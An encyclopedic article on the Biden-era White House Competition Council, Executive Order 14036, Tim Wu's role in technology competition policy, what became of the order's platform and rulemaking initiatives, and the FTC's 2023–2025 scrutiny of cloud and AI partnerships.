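# The White House Competition Council, Tim Wu and technology competition policy at the National Economic Council

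## The 2021 competition order and the council it created

The White House Competition Council was a body of cabinet members and agency heads that coordinated United States policy on competition between companies. President Joe Biden created it on July 9, 2021, by signing *Executive Order 14036* (2021), "Promoting Competition in the American Economy". In the order, Biden also asked more than a dozen agencies to use their existing powers to make markets more competitive, in fields from hearing aids to internet platforms. Tim Wu, a law professor and critic of large technology companies, helped write the order. President Donald Trump revoked it in August 2025.

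Biden made the director of the National Economic Council (NEC), a White House office, chair of the council. President Bill Clinton founded the NEC through *Executive Order 12835* (1993) and gave it four functions: to coordinate economic policy-making, to coordinate economic advice to the president, to keep programs consistent with the president's goals, and to monitor how agencies carry out the president's agenda. Clinton did not give it power to sue a company, block a merger or write a regulation, so it works by convening the officials who have those powers.

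### Antitrust law and the argument over its purpose

Three statutes form the core of federal antitrust law, according to a guide by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits monopolization and agreements that restrain trade. Courts apply the ban on restraints only to unreasonable ones, but they allow no defense for a few practices, such as price fixing and bid rigging. The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly", and since 1976 companies have had to notify the government before large mergers. The Federal Trade Commission Act, also from 1914, created the FTC and bans "unfair methods of competition", which include some conduct the Sherman Act doesn't cover. Congress wrote all three laws in general terms and left judges to apply them case by case.

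The FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division share federal enforcement, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. State attorneys general can also sue, though private parties bring most antitrust suits, according to a companion guide from the FTC. Private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act, however. Herbert Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, counted that as an advantage in *President Biden's Executive Order on Promoting Competition* (2021). He reasoned that the FTC could use its own statute to go further than the Sherman Act without exposing companies to many private claims for triple damages.

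The antitrust statutes are so general that how they are applied depends heavily on their perceived purpose. For about forty years the dominant approach has been the consumer welfare standard, the view that antitrust should judge conduct by its effect on consumers, chiefly through price, output and quality. Neo-Brandeisians, including Wu, believe antitrust should also limit concentrated private power and protect the competitive process. They are named after Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who sided with small shops against chain stores a century ago.

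Household batteries illustrate the difference. Amazon sells its own brand beside Duracell's on its own website. Hovenkamp argued that Amazon's brand forces Duracell to cut its price, so banning it would cost shoppers money and mainly help Duracell's owner, Berkshire Hathaway. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2021) warned about this arrangement in general because a company that runs a marketplace can see which of the small sellers' products do well, copy them, and display the copies more prominently. Hovenkamp also wanted the FTC to investigate that sort of conduct, but to judge it by its effect on output and prices.

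According to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden at Signing of an Executive Order Promoting Competition* (2021), Biden said that the country had taken the wrong path forty years earlier by following Robert Bork, the jurist most closely associated with the consumer welfare standard, and that "the experiment failed". The order itself is milder. Hovenkamp found nothing in it that called for breaking up any company or criticized large size as such, and he thought it fell short of the "progressive" label that commentators had given it. He also found nothing about political power beyond one passage from an old Supreme Court opinion. This is not quite right, since the order's opening sentence lists "democratic accountability" among the things that excessive concentration threatens.

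Others read the same text very differently. Sean Heather (2025), in *White Paper Assessing the Impact of the Neo Brandeisian Movement*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, called it the manifesto of the neo-Brandeisian movement. By contrast, the LPE Project's *Fair Competition Policy Without a Fair Competition Philosophy* faulted the drafters for condemning "unfair" practices without explaining what makes a practice unfair. Hovenkamp's reading fits the operative clauses best, because the neo-Brandeisian element is mostly in the preamble and Biden's speech.

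### "Shall" and "encouraged"

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It cannot impose obligations on companies, and any later president, acting alone, can revoke it, as Susan Dudley (2021), a scholar of regulation at George Washington University, explained the week after the signing. Regulations that agencies write in response are harder to undo because repealing one requires a new rulemaking.

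The 2021 order made no new law. It relied on statutes that Congress had already passed, and its text lists the antitrust laws as well as industry laws such as the Packers and Stockyards Act for meat and the Telecommunications Act. In this whole-of-government approach, agencies would use regulation, procurement and sector-specific laws, as well as antitrust lawsuits, to promote competition. Under section 6, nobody can go to court to enforce the order, and agencies must carry it out within existing law.

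The order requires cabinet secretaries to take the actions it lists, using the word "shall", but only encourages the heads of independent agencies to act. Congress meant to shield those agency heads from presidential direction. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Biden Signs Sweeping Market Competition/Concentration Order* traced the difference to Supreme Court decisions that began with *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. As the law stood in 2021, a president could dismiss a cabinet secretary for ignoring a lawful instruction but could not dismiss an FTC commissioner for the same reason.

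Two provisions on technology show how the order requires action from some officials and only encourages it from others. Under section 5(r)(iii), the secretary of commerce "shall" study the market for mobile apps within one year, consulting the attorney general and the FTC chair and hearing from interested parties in an open process. The secretary must report to the council's chair with recommendations for improving competition and reducing barriers to entry. Section 5(h)(iv), on unfair competition in major internet marketplaces, allows the FTC chair to comply without acting. It encourages the chair, "in the Chair's discretion", to consider working with the other commissioners to use the agency's rulemaking power, where appropriate and consistent with the law.

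The choice between the two verbs does not exactly match the division between cabinet and independent agencies. The president can dismiss the attorney general, a cabinet member, at will, yet Biden only "encouraged" the attorney general to enforce the antitrust laws vigorously and to review the merger guidelines. Presumably the drafters wanted to keep the president at some distance from decisions about whom to prosecute.

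The order set some firm deadlines for agencies. The Transportation Department had 45 days to propose a rule on baggage fee refunds, and the health department had 120 days to propose one on over-the-counter hearing aids. Eric Posner (2021), a law professor at the University of Chicago, therefore went too far when he wrote that the order "doesn't actually order anything", though he thought its anti-monopoly stand was important. Dudley counted 28 uses of "shall" in almost 7,000 words, against an average of about 11 in orders since 1994. But thirteen of the 28 set up the council and its procedures, and only twelve are in section 5, which contains the tasks for agencies. Posner was nearly right about internet platforms, because the only firm assignments that dealt with large technology companies were two reports, the study of mobile apps and a Treasury assessment of how such companies' entry into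 consumer finance affects competition.

### What the order contains on technology

In the order's preamble, the White House credited the information technology sector with decades of innovation but accused "a small number of dominant Internet platforms" of shutting out new entrants, extracting monopoly profits and gathering intimate personal information for their own advantage. It also said that small businesses depended on these platforms to survive and that the platforms' hold on advertising had helped to close local newspapers.

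A statement of enforcement policy follows. Biden committed his administration to using the antitrust laws against problems that arise from six sources:

- serial mergers, in which a company buys many others in succession
- the acquisition of nascent competitors, meaning young firms that might have grown into rivals
- the aggregation of data
- unfair competition in "attention markets", where companies compete for users' time and sell it to advertisers
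- the surveillance of users
- network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as more people join

The fact sheet gives the reasoning for the first two. The largest platforms had bought hundreds of companies in ten years, allegedly including some "killer acquisitions" meant to shut down a threat, and federal agencies had too often let the deals through without examining them seriously. Hovenkamp agreed that many such purchases were probably meant to stop a new competitor from emerging, and thought the existing merger guidelines had missed the problem because they focused on whether a merger would raise prices. The last item puzzled him because it treated network effects as a wrong, when they are a large part of what makes telephones and the internet useful. He would have preferred a policy of keeping networked markets open.

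Biden also encouraged the FTC to consider rules on data collection and surveillance, and on restrictions that stop owners from repairing their own devices. He encouraged the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider restoring net neutrality, under which internet providers must treat all online services equally. The order also restates that the government may challenge past mergers, including ones that earlier administrations had not challenged.

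In one sentence of the order, Biden stated as policy that the answer to foreign monopolies and cartels is "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization" but competition and innovation by firms of every size. He thereby rejected an argument often made by defenders of large technology companies, that the United States needs those companies at full size to compete with firms that foreign governments support.

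The order does not mention artificial intelligence or cloud computing, and it does not name any technology company. Some of its language is broad enough to cover AI, especially the commitment to meet "the challenges posed by new industries and technologies" and the concern with data and young competitors. But nobody at the FTC or in a cabinet department received a task about AI or the cloud in July 2021.

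### The council

Section 4 of the order established the Competition Council, with the NEC director as chair. It named nine other members: the secretaries of the Treasury, defense, agriculture, commerce, labor, health and transportation, the attorney general, and the administrator of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews draft regulations for the president. "To the extent consistent with their respective statutory authorities and obligations", the chair also had to invite the heads of five agencies outside the cabinet, which were the FTC, the FCC, the Federal Maritime Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads. The chair could invite others as well.

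Biden gave the council four tasks: to see that agencies carried out the order's actions, to develop procedures for agencies with overlapping responsibilities, to find further administrative actions that would serve the same policy, and to identify changes that only Congress could make. It was to meet twice a year unless the chair thought a meeting unnecessary. Each agency paid its own expenses, and the council could not overrule a member by vote.

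The council could, however, keep track of the agencies' work. Each member had 30 days to name a senior official who would answer for the agency's work on competition. Departments also had to send the chair eleven reports, including the two on technology and others on alcohol, seeds, the defense industry and labor markets. All but the one on seeds had a deadline, ranging from 45 days to a year after the signing. An official who must report to the president's economic adviser by a fixed date, and then meet with colleagues who have finished their share, has a reason to act. For the cabinet departments, this pressure probably mattered more than any single clause in section 5.

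Under Section 4(d), the "Council shall not discuss any current or anticipated enforcement actions." Members could discuss a proposed rule, a study, a procurement policy or a bill, but not whether the FTC should sue a particular platform or the Justice Department should challenge a particular merger. Anyone who credits or blames the council for a lawsuit against a technology company therefore has to explain how it brought about a suit it was barred from discussing. Under a related safeguard in Section 3, agencies that share responsibility for a merger should seek the views of the antitrust enforcers in major cases, but each must still apply its own legal standard and reach its own judgment.

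### The objections of 2021

Business groups criticized the order on the day Biden signed it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) rejected the premise that the economy is too concentrated, objected to a "government knows best" approach, and promised to fight government-set prices and the politicization of antitrust. Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large companies, worried in its *Statement on Executive Order on Promoting Competition in the American Economy* (2021) that so broad an order could weaken American competitiveness. Dudley (2021), in *President Biden's New Order*, found some of the actions promising but called the order as a whole a "central plan" and expected many of the actions to inhibit competition.

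This dispute is partly about facts. The White House claimed in its fact sheet that in over 75 percent of industries, a smaller number of large companies controlled more of the business than twenty years earlier. Hovenkamp put little trust in concentration figures because the census data researchers most often use match real markets so poorly that they are nearly useless. He preferred to measure the gap between companies' prices and their costs. That gap has widened since the 1980s, so he accepted the order's diagnosis of declining competition, but he warned that weak antitrust enforcement explains only part of the decline.

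The charge of central planning fits some provisions better than others. Biden told agencies to rescind regulations that "create unnecessary barriers to entry", and the items on hearing aids and occupational licenses would remove government restrictions. The American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the order, granted that the licensing provisions could help markets. But net neutrality is plainly regulation. Hovenkamp defended it with the standard economic argument that government should leave markets alone where they work and, where they fail, write rules that imitate competition as closely as possible. He added that this holds only if the government can avoid playing favorites. The Chamber's complaint about government-set prices also had a basis, though not in the technology provisions. In the order, Biden backed legislation to let Medicare negotiate drug prices and to cap their increases.

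The other main objection concerned the independence of agencies. The American Action Forum's *Competition EO Further Blurs Independence of Agencies* called the order the broadest and most specific attempt by a president in recent history to get particular policies from independent agencies. Biden listed the rules he wanted, whereas President Barack Obama's 2016 competition order had "strongly encouraged" independent agencies to comply but named no outcome. When Trump wanted the FCC to act on social media, he had directed the Commerce Department to petition for a rule, as any citizen may. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Biden's Executive Order Moves the U.S. One Step Closer to Rule by Decree* charged more harshly that the drafters had treated independence as "purely nominal", but conceded that existing law authorized everything in the order. RealClearMarkets' *Biden Can't Increase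 Competition With More Biden* (2021) partly blamed the agencies, arguing that a truly independent chair would have rebuked the president and invited him to file a public comment like anyone else.

Formally, independent agencies could refuse to follow the order. The law firm Reed Smith told its clients that the FTC and FCC had no obligation to carry out White House directives. Even an FTC chair who agreed with Biden had to work with the other commissioners to make a rule. Some agency heads also insisted on their independence. Martin Oberman, who chaired the railroad board, welcomed the order in a statement that the Eno Center for Transportation reprinted, but he stressed that keeping the board independent was "vital". He added that the measures he planned to pursue were already pending or had been recommended by the board's staff or stakeholders.

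The American Action Forum also described a constitutional defense. The president is responsible for executing the laws, and independent agencies are part of the executive branch. Several Justice Department opinions had concluded that a president could go further than Biden did and subject these agencies' regulations to White House review.

Biden's informal influence over the agencies is harder to defend. At the signing, he said that he expected the agencies to act, "and they know this", and he called Lina Khan, the FTC chair, up to stand with him and the cabinet. He told the audience that his order called on the FTC "to ban or limit" non-compete clauses, which stop workers from joining a rival employer, but the text only encourages the chair to consider working with colleagues on the matter. Section 4(d) does not resolve this concern either, because it covers enforcement but not rulemaking,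 which was most of what Biden wanted from the independent agencies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce focused on this gap in its *Letter on the Legal Implications of White House Interactions with Independent Agencies*. It objected to contacts between the White House and these agencies, including through the council, on questions that the agencies are legally required to consider through their own procedures. The American Action Forum expected later presidents to copy Biden's method whatever their policies, and it thought that only Congress could settle how independent the agencies should be.

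## Tim Wu at the White House and the results on technology

### Wu's ideas before 2021

Tim Wu had been writing about the power of private companies for almost twenty years before he helped draft the 2021 order. He coined the phrase "net neutrality" in 2002, as Burstein noted in *Competition Policy Gets a Top Spot in the White House* (2021). His curriculum vitae also lists government posts as a senior adviser at the FTC from 2011 to 2013, as enforcement counsel to New York's attorney general, and at the NEC in 2016 and 2017.

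Wu made his political case most fully in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), a book whose title comes from Brandeis. He argued that Congress passed the antitrust laws to limit private power, but that from the 1970s judges and officials applied them only to protect against higher prices and let most mergers through. In his view, the resulting concentration widened inequality, and people who felt powerless turned to nationalist leaders, as Germans had in the 1930s. He counted 67 acquisitions by Facebook, 91 by Amazon and 214 by Google, almost none of which the government had opposed. He wanted stricter merger review, large monopolization cases and the break-up of some companies.

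Wu did not want judges to decide cases on this political theory. In ProMarket's *A Conversation with Tim Wu* (2023), the transcript of a public interview from that April, he said that his concern for democracy belonged "more in the preamble than it is in the test". The 2021 order has the same structure. He preferred to test whether conduct harms the competitive process, and he wanted courts to presume certain conduct illegal. He objected to the consumer welfare standard on practical grounds, because it tends to make every plaintiff prove a price increase, even when the harm is a rival kept out or an invention that never reaches the market.

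The order's references to attention markets and nascent competitors probably came from Wu, who had published "Blind Spot: Attention Markets and the Law" in 2019 and, with Scott Hemphill, "Nascent Competitors" in 2020.

An earlier article on rulemaking mattered even more to the Competition Council. Wu told ProMarket that it contained the seeds of the council, because it showed how much the government could do through rules instead of lawsuits. Wu thought the best competition rules separate two products that companies have always sold together. In the 1970s, for example, the FCC let customers plug any device into a phone jack. People expected cheaper telephones, but they also got answering machines, fax machines and then modems, which made home internet service possible.

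### A post without legal powers

The White House announced Wu's appointment as special assistant to the president for technology and competition policy on March 5, 2021. Like the NEC, Wu couldn't sue or make rules, and as Burstein explained at the time, Wu didn't command agency staff or set an agency's agenda either. He could draft documents for the president to sign, bring officials together and press them to act. In a 2020 report for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, he and several former antitrust officials had recommended a White House competition office to do this sort of work.

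Wu recalled an internal plan, jokingly titled "the grand unified theory of antitrust revival", with about five parts. The president would state a firm antitrust policy, agencies across the government would use their own competition statutes, and believers in strong enforcement would run the antitrust agencies. The White House would also place competition experts in other departments and look for judges with suitable views. The 2021 order covered the first two parts. For the third, Biden appointed Lina Khan to the FTC and Jonathan Kanter to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Wu said the White House had only partly carried out the plan to place experts. On judges, he admitted that the administration had fallen well short of Ronald Reagan, who appointed Robert Bork, Frank Easterbrook and Richard Posner. This later hurt the administration, because judges decided whether the most ambitious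 rules survived.

In Columbia Law School's *How to Change 40 Years of Policy in 22 Months*, Wu called the order "over the long term, the most significant thing I did". He and his colleagues also persuaded Biden to meet with the cabinet about competition every six months, so that its members would feel accountable. He told ProMarket that agencies often left their competition powers unused because using them angered the industries they regulate. When officials compared a proposal to standing on a landmine, he answered, "We'll stand on the landmine for you." A distillers' lobby can frighten the office that regulates alcohol, but it is only one of many groups that complain to the White House.

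This is the best first-hand description of how the council worked, though it comes from someone with an interest in its success. It also supports part of the Chamber of Commerce's complaint about independent agencies, because Wu spoke of "constant pressure on agencies" and gave the FCC as an example of an agency with competition powers. He did not think that pressure should extend to individual cases. In *The President's role in antitrust policy* (2023), Wu welcomed the presidency's return to setting policy, but recalled that Theodore Roosevelt's opponent in 1904 accused him of using antitrust threats to raise campaign money.

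The council met three times while Wu was in office. Brian Deese, then the NEC director, chaired the first meeting on September 10, 2021, and asked agencies for ideas beyond the order's 72 initiatives, according to the White House (2021). Biden attended the second on January 24, 2022, and praised members for meeting every deadline so far, according to the White House (2022). The third, on September 26, 2022, focused mainly on hidden fees. Biden told agencies to cut them and to show results by the next meeting, the White House (2022) reported.

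These meetings dealt little with technology apart from repair and broadband. Wu said he and his colleagues had wanted a conversation that was "not all about Big Tech", because officials had neglected farming and other markets. At the April 2023 interview, an audience member objected that technology companies innovate quickly and compete hard with one another. Wu responded by comparing platforms to nineteenth-century railroads, which were smaller than many other industries but which every other industry depended on.

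### Platform accountability and the two bills

The White House did most of its work on platforms outside the council. On January 19, 2022, officials heard from entrepreneurs and smaller businesses about competing in sectors dominated by a few platforms, according to the White House's *Readout of Listening Session on Addressing Barriers to Competition and Innovation* (2022). After a second session on September 8, the White House published six principles. They called for more competition, federal privacy law, stronger protection for children, an end to platforms' special legal immunity for what users post, openness about algorithms, and a stop to discriminatory automated decisions. Axios' *White House lists 6 ways to hold tech platforms accountable* (2022) reported that critics of the industry were looking to the executive branch because Congress had stalled. But the principles had no legal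 force, and most needed Congress to act. The main competition bill was stuck in the Senate (Hendrix, 2022).

Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, sponsored that bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. It would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products over those of businesses that depend on the platform. Amazon, for example, could not have unfairly ranked its own batteries above Duracell's. The Justice Department, the FTC and state attorneys general would have enforced it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act*.

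The Open App Markets Act was narrower. It applied to companies whose app stores had more than 50 million users in the United States, which in practice meant Apple and Google. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open App Markets Act*, the bill would have barred them from forcing developers to use their payment systems, requiring developers to charge at least as much in other stores, or punishing developers who charged less there. It would also have required Apple and Google to allow rival app stores.

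The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the platform bill by 16 votes to 6 and the app store bill by 20 to 2 in early 2022, but neither reached the Senate floor. The Los Angeles Times' *How big tech defeated the biggest antitrust push in decades* (2022), based on 45 interviews, described a campaign in which technology companies and their trade groups spent more than $100 million on lobbying over two years and $130 million on advertising, much of it in states with vulnerable Democrats.

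The platform bill also lost support over content moderation. That spring, a group of internet law scholars, some of whom had received funding from Google, warned that the bill could make it harder for companies to remove misinformation and hate speech. Four Democratic senators asked for changes to protect such moderation. If Klobuchar had agreed, she would have lost Republicans who thought platforms already removed too much. She did not make the changes, and Democrats withdrew their support. Her office said it had made more than 150 other changes, but several senators found her inflexible.

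Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, said the platform bill did not have the votes to pass. Don't Break What Works (2022), an industry campaign, also insisted that it never had the 60 votes it needed. Grassley counted more than 20 Republicans in favor, according to TIME's *Schumer Kills Bills Big Tech Feared Most* (2022), so the sponsors could have lost ten of the Senate's 50 Democratic votes and still passed it. But some Republicans had withdrawn their support by autumn, so his count may have been out of date. The dispute was never settled because Schumer did not hold a vote.

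The White House was partly to blame for the bills' failure. According to TIME, it began lobbying Schumer and the House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, only in November 2022, about nine months after the committee votes and weeks before the session ended. Congress did give the two antitrust agencies an extra $85 million and raise the fees companies pay for reviews of large mergers. Wu counted the failure among his unfinished business and told the audience at Columbia that he had left "ten times more cynical" about Congress.

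Senators have since revived both bills. Senator Blackburn's office announced a new Open App Markets Act in June 2025. Grassley, who now chairs the Judiciary Committee, reintroduced the platform bill with Klobuchar on June 10, 2026. According to their fact sheet, the new version covers platforms that average at least $175 billion in annual revenue and reach 34 percent of American households or users. Industry groups opposed it again within days, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026).

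### From request to outcome

The Commerce Department published its study of mobile apps on February 1, 2023, nearly seven months after the order's deadline. It found that the way Apple and Google ran their app stores stifled competition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Apple and Google app stores get thumbs-down from White House* (2023). The department wanted users to be able to install apps from other sources and developers to have a choice of payment systems. It had no power to require either, and the bill that would have done so had died six weeks earlier. American Action Forum's *President's Competition Council Focuses on Resort Fees, TV Cancellation Fees* criticized the study for mostly ignoring the benefits of exclusive app stores and the security risks of opening phones up. The Treasury had published the other required technology report, on large technology companies in consumer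 finance, in November 2022.

Twelve days after Biden signed the order, the FTC voted unanimously to step up enforcement against illegal repair restrictions. It then reached settlements with makers of grills, motorcycles and generators. Brainard (2023), in *Remarks as Prepared by NEC Director and White House Competition Council Chair*, also credited Biden's support with prompting Apple and Microsoft to announce that they would let people fix their own devices. Shareholders had been pressing both companies to do this, so the order was at most part of the reason. In January 2025 the FTC sued the tractor maker Deere over repair restrictions, but it never wrote the general repair rule that Biden had encouraged.

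**Data collection.** In August 2022 the FTC asked the public whether it should regulate "commercial surveillance", its term for the business of collecting and profiting from information about people. Such a consumer protection rule requires a slow procedure with several rounds of comment. Khan left the FTC in January 2025 without proposing one.

**Internet marketplaces.** The FTC did not propose a rule on unfair competition in internet marketplaces either. It sued Amazon in September 2023 over its treatment of sellers, but the council could not discuss lawsuits. Any marketplace rule would also have relied on a power that the FTC was already testing in another field.

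In January 2023 the FTC proposed to ban nearly all non-compete clauses and estimated that the ban would raise workers' pay by almost $300 billion a year. It adopted the ban on April 23, 2024, by a vote of three to two. It relied on a short passage in the FTC Act that lets it make rules to carry out the statute. A federal appeals court had upheld that power in 1973, in a case about octane labels on gasoline pumps, but the FTC had seldom used it since.

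On August 20, 2024, Judge Ada Brown of the federal district court in Dallas set the ban aside nationwide in *Ryan v. FTC*. She held that the passage lets the FTC write procedural rules but not ban business practices as unfair methods of competition. She also found the rule far too broad for the evidence behind it. A federal judge in Pennsylvania had sided with the FTC a month earlier, so an appeals court might have revived the ban. In September 2025, under a chair Trump had chosen, the FTC dropped its appeal. The 1973 decision still stands in Washington, D.C., but a future FTC that wants to write rules for internet marketplaces can expect a challenge in Texas.

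The FCC could not restore net neutrality rules for more than two years because its four commissioners were evenly split and the Senate did not confirm a fifth. It restored the rules on April 25, 2024. On January 2, 2025, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati struck them down, holding that the Communications Act does not let the FCC regulate internet providers in this way. Earlier courts had deferred to the FCC whichever way it read the statute, but the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in June 2024. State net neutrality laws such as California's remain.

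The **merger guidelines** explain how the FTC and the Justice Department decide which mergers to challenge. The agencies published a draft on July 19, 2023, the day of the council's fifth meeting, and the final text on December 18. To measure concentration, they square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a merger of companies with shares of 10 and 6 percent adds 120 points. Since 2010 the agencies had presumed a merger harmful if it raised the score by more than 200 points to above 2,500. They now presume a merger illegal if it raises the score by more than 100 points and either brings the total above 1,800 or gives the merged company over 30 percent of the market.

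The guidelines also address several of the order's concerns about technology. The agencies may examine a series of acquisitions together, ask whether a deal removes a potential rival or entrenches a dominant company, and treat platforms as a special case. They may also challenge minority stake purchases. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they affect which deals companies attempt. Andrew Ferguson, Trump's FTC chair, kept them in force in February 2025.

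### The council after Wu

Wu left in the first week of January 2023. SiliconANGLE's *White House antitrust adviser Tim Wu to depart next week* (2022) reported the December 30 announcement of his departure. At the council's fourth meeting, on February 1, Biden asked Congress for a law against "junk fees" on tickets, hotels, airline seats and phone contracts, according to the White House (2023). The Chamber of Commerce suggested renaming the council the "Washington Micromanaging the Economy Council" in *U.S. Chamber Response to White House Competition Council Meeting* (2023).

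Lael Brainard, previously vice chair of the Federal Reserve, succeeded Deese that month and continued in the same direction. But the turn toward fees and prices had begun under Wu, who defended it. He described two tracks, one for technical work such as the merger guidelines and the other for measures the president liked to talk about. No president would give a speech on merger guidelines, he said, but people understood junk fees. The drawback of this choice was that platforms fitted neither track well once the bills had failed.

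Wu said in April 2023 that the White House had "thrown together" the council and needed to give it a more permanent staff. In July, Biden made Hannah Garden-Monheit, already at the NEC, director for Competition Council policy. Wu told Reuters that the new post "cements the White House role in antitrust policy and ensures a lasting impact". By November, Garden-Monheit was preparing to leave to run the FTC's policy planning office, a move MLex reported in *US FTC to see personnel changes*.

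The fifth meeting, on July 19, 2023, covered rental fees, food prices and the draft guidelines, according to the White House (2023). The sixth, on March 5, 2024, appears to have been the last. The White House (2024) reported that Biden announced a "Strike Force" on unfair and illegal pricing, and that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau presented a rule to cut the average credit card late fee from $32 to $8. A federal judge in Texas blocked the late fee rule in May 2024 and threw it out in April 2025.

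### How much lasted

When Wu left, the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group allied with him, credited Biden and Wu with ending forty years of tolerance for monopolies in *Tim Wu's White House Tenure Marks Historic Antimonopoly Shift*. But two months later, Sisco reported in *Biden's Former Antitrust Guru Issues A Warning* that Wu had warned of a "premature declaration of victory" and an almost certain backlash.

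*Neo-Brandeis Goes to Washington*, a 2025 essay by a University of Michigan law professor, concludes that "the revolution did not happen". By its count, Khan, Kanter and Wu did not increase antitrust enforcement, had "relatively little to show" for their reforms and did not finish any new civil case outside mergers. The essay adds that any verdict will be provisional for decades. Some of the cases have done better since. In April 2025 a court ruled against Google in the Justice Department's 2023 suit over its advertising business, and that June a judge refused to dismiss the department's suit against Apple. These results reflect Biden's choice of enforcers more than the order.

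The critics are mostly right about the order's technology items. No new federal rule on platforms, data, net neutrality or non-competes is in force. The merger guidelines are the main exception, and they lasted partly because they rely on existing legal powers.

The hearing aid rule is better evidence for Wu's ideas. The Food and Drug Administration allowed sales without a prescription from October 2022, and Wu told ProMarket that he hoped electronics companies such as Apple would enter the market. In September 2024 the agency authorized software that turns Apple's earphones into hearing aids. Congress had ordered the hearing aid rule in a 2017 law, whereas the FTC and the FCC had to rely on much older and vaguer laws for their rules.

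## Federal scrutiny of AI partnerships and cloud computing, 2023 to January 2025

### The cloud inquiry

Federal competition officials began examining AI through their work on cloud computing, the renting of computing power over the internet. On March 22, 2023, FTC staff asked the public about the practices of cloud service providers, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The FTC's Office of Technology, opened only a month earlier, ran the inquiry with the agency's competition and consumer protection lawyers.

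The FTC's *Solicitation for Public Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers* contained twenty questions, half about market power and half about security. In the ninth, the only one mainly about AI, FTC staff asked whether AI products depend on the cloud they are built on and how AI would affect competition among providers.

Most of the 102 comments dealt with competition, according to the FTC staff's summary. Many commenters objected to software licenses that make a program hard to run on a rival's cloud. Others objected to egress fees, which customers pay to move their data out, and to contracts that give a discount in return for minimum spending. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a group that campaigns against corporate concentration, argued in its *Comment Letter on Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers 2023* (2023) that egress fees keep customers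 from using several clouds and so shut out small providers. In *FTC Cloud Computing RFI*, written for the International Center for Law & Economics, Albrecht and Manne (2023) called competition among providers intense.

A few commenters raised a newer concern that some cloud service providers were investing in AI developers with credits usable only on the investor's own cloud, which might lock the developers in. Staff did not settle any of these disputes. They ended their November 2023 summary by asking whether there were signs that cloud markets were "less than fully competitive".

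### Competition in Executive Order 14110

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which was mostly about AI safety and the government's own use of AI. In section 2(b) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he made competition part of his AI policy. The government would address the risk that dominant firms use "semiconductors, computing power, cloud storage, and data to disadvantage competitors".

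Section 5.3 of the order required agencies that made AI policy to use their powers to promote competition, including by dealing with concentrated control of key inputs. The Commerce Department had to open its semiconductor research programs to startups and small firms. Biden also encouraged the FTC to consider using its existing powers, including rulemaking, to keep AI markets fair. He could not easily have required the FTC to act, because the order's definition of "agency" left out independent regulators.

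The clause on the FTC closely resembles the rulemaking clauses of the 2021 order, which probably served as a model. But Biden created a separate White House AI Council for the work instead of giving it to the Competition Council. The NEC director was one of the AI Council's more than two dozen members but did not chair it.

### The orders to five companies

By January 2024, the largest cloud providers had put billions of dollars into two AI developers, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. In these AI partnerships, the provider invests in the developer and supplies it with computing, usually without acquiring it. On January 25, 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, and Anthropic to provide information about their deals. FTC Chair Lina Khan said the agency wanted to know whether the deals let dominant firms "exert undue influence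 or gain privileged access" (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC launches inquiry into artificial intelligence deals such as Microsoft's OpenAI partnership*).

The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to supply information without accusing them of breaking the law. In this 6(b) study it asked each company for five things:

- the agreements, and the strategic reasons for them
- evidence of how far one partner could influence the other's decisions on products, prices and staff
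- senior managers' analyses of the deal's effect on competition
- documents on exclusivity, privileged access, and competition in cloud computing and AI
- whatever the company had already given to other governments

The study covered only three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Staff chose them because press reports showed them to be the largest.

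While the companies were answering, the two antitrust agencies divided up possible investigations of AI companies. Because they share enforcement, they agree on which of them will take a company before either opens a case. According to press reports, they agreed in June 2024 that the Justice Department would take Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, and the FTC would take Microsoft and OpenAI. A similar division in 2019, under Trump, preceded the lawsuits against Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple. Unlike the 6(b) study, this was enforcement work, but such an agreement does not mean that anyone has broken the law.

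### What the staff learned about the partnerships

The FTC published the results on January 17, 2025, three days before Biden left office. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) draws on company documents submitted through September 2024 and public information through January 2025. Staff made no finding of illegality. They did not define a market, measure market shares, or collect evidence from rival developers or cloud customers, and they did not fully analyze the effects on competition.

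Confidentiality also limits the study. Staff redacted names and figures and often wrote that "at least one" partnership contained a term, so readers usually can't tell which company agreed to it. A striking term may appear in only one of the three deals.

The cloud providers held large stakes or rights to profits, and in several cases took a share of revenue from their partner's models. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic, while Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion. Some companies' documents treated an eventual takeover as possible. The concern is that a provider that owns part of one developer and also sells computing to that developer's rivals might gain by serving them late, badly or at a high price. This would be profitable only if the rivals had nowhere else to go and the provider gained more from its stake than it lost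 in cloud sales.

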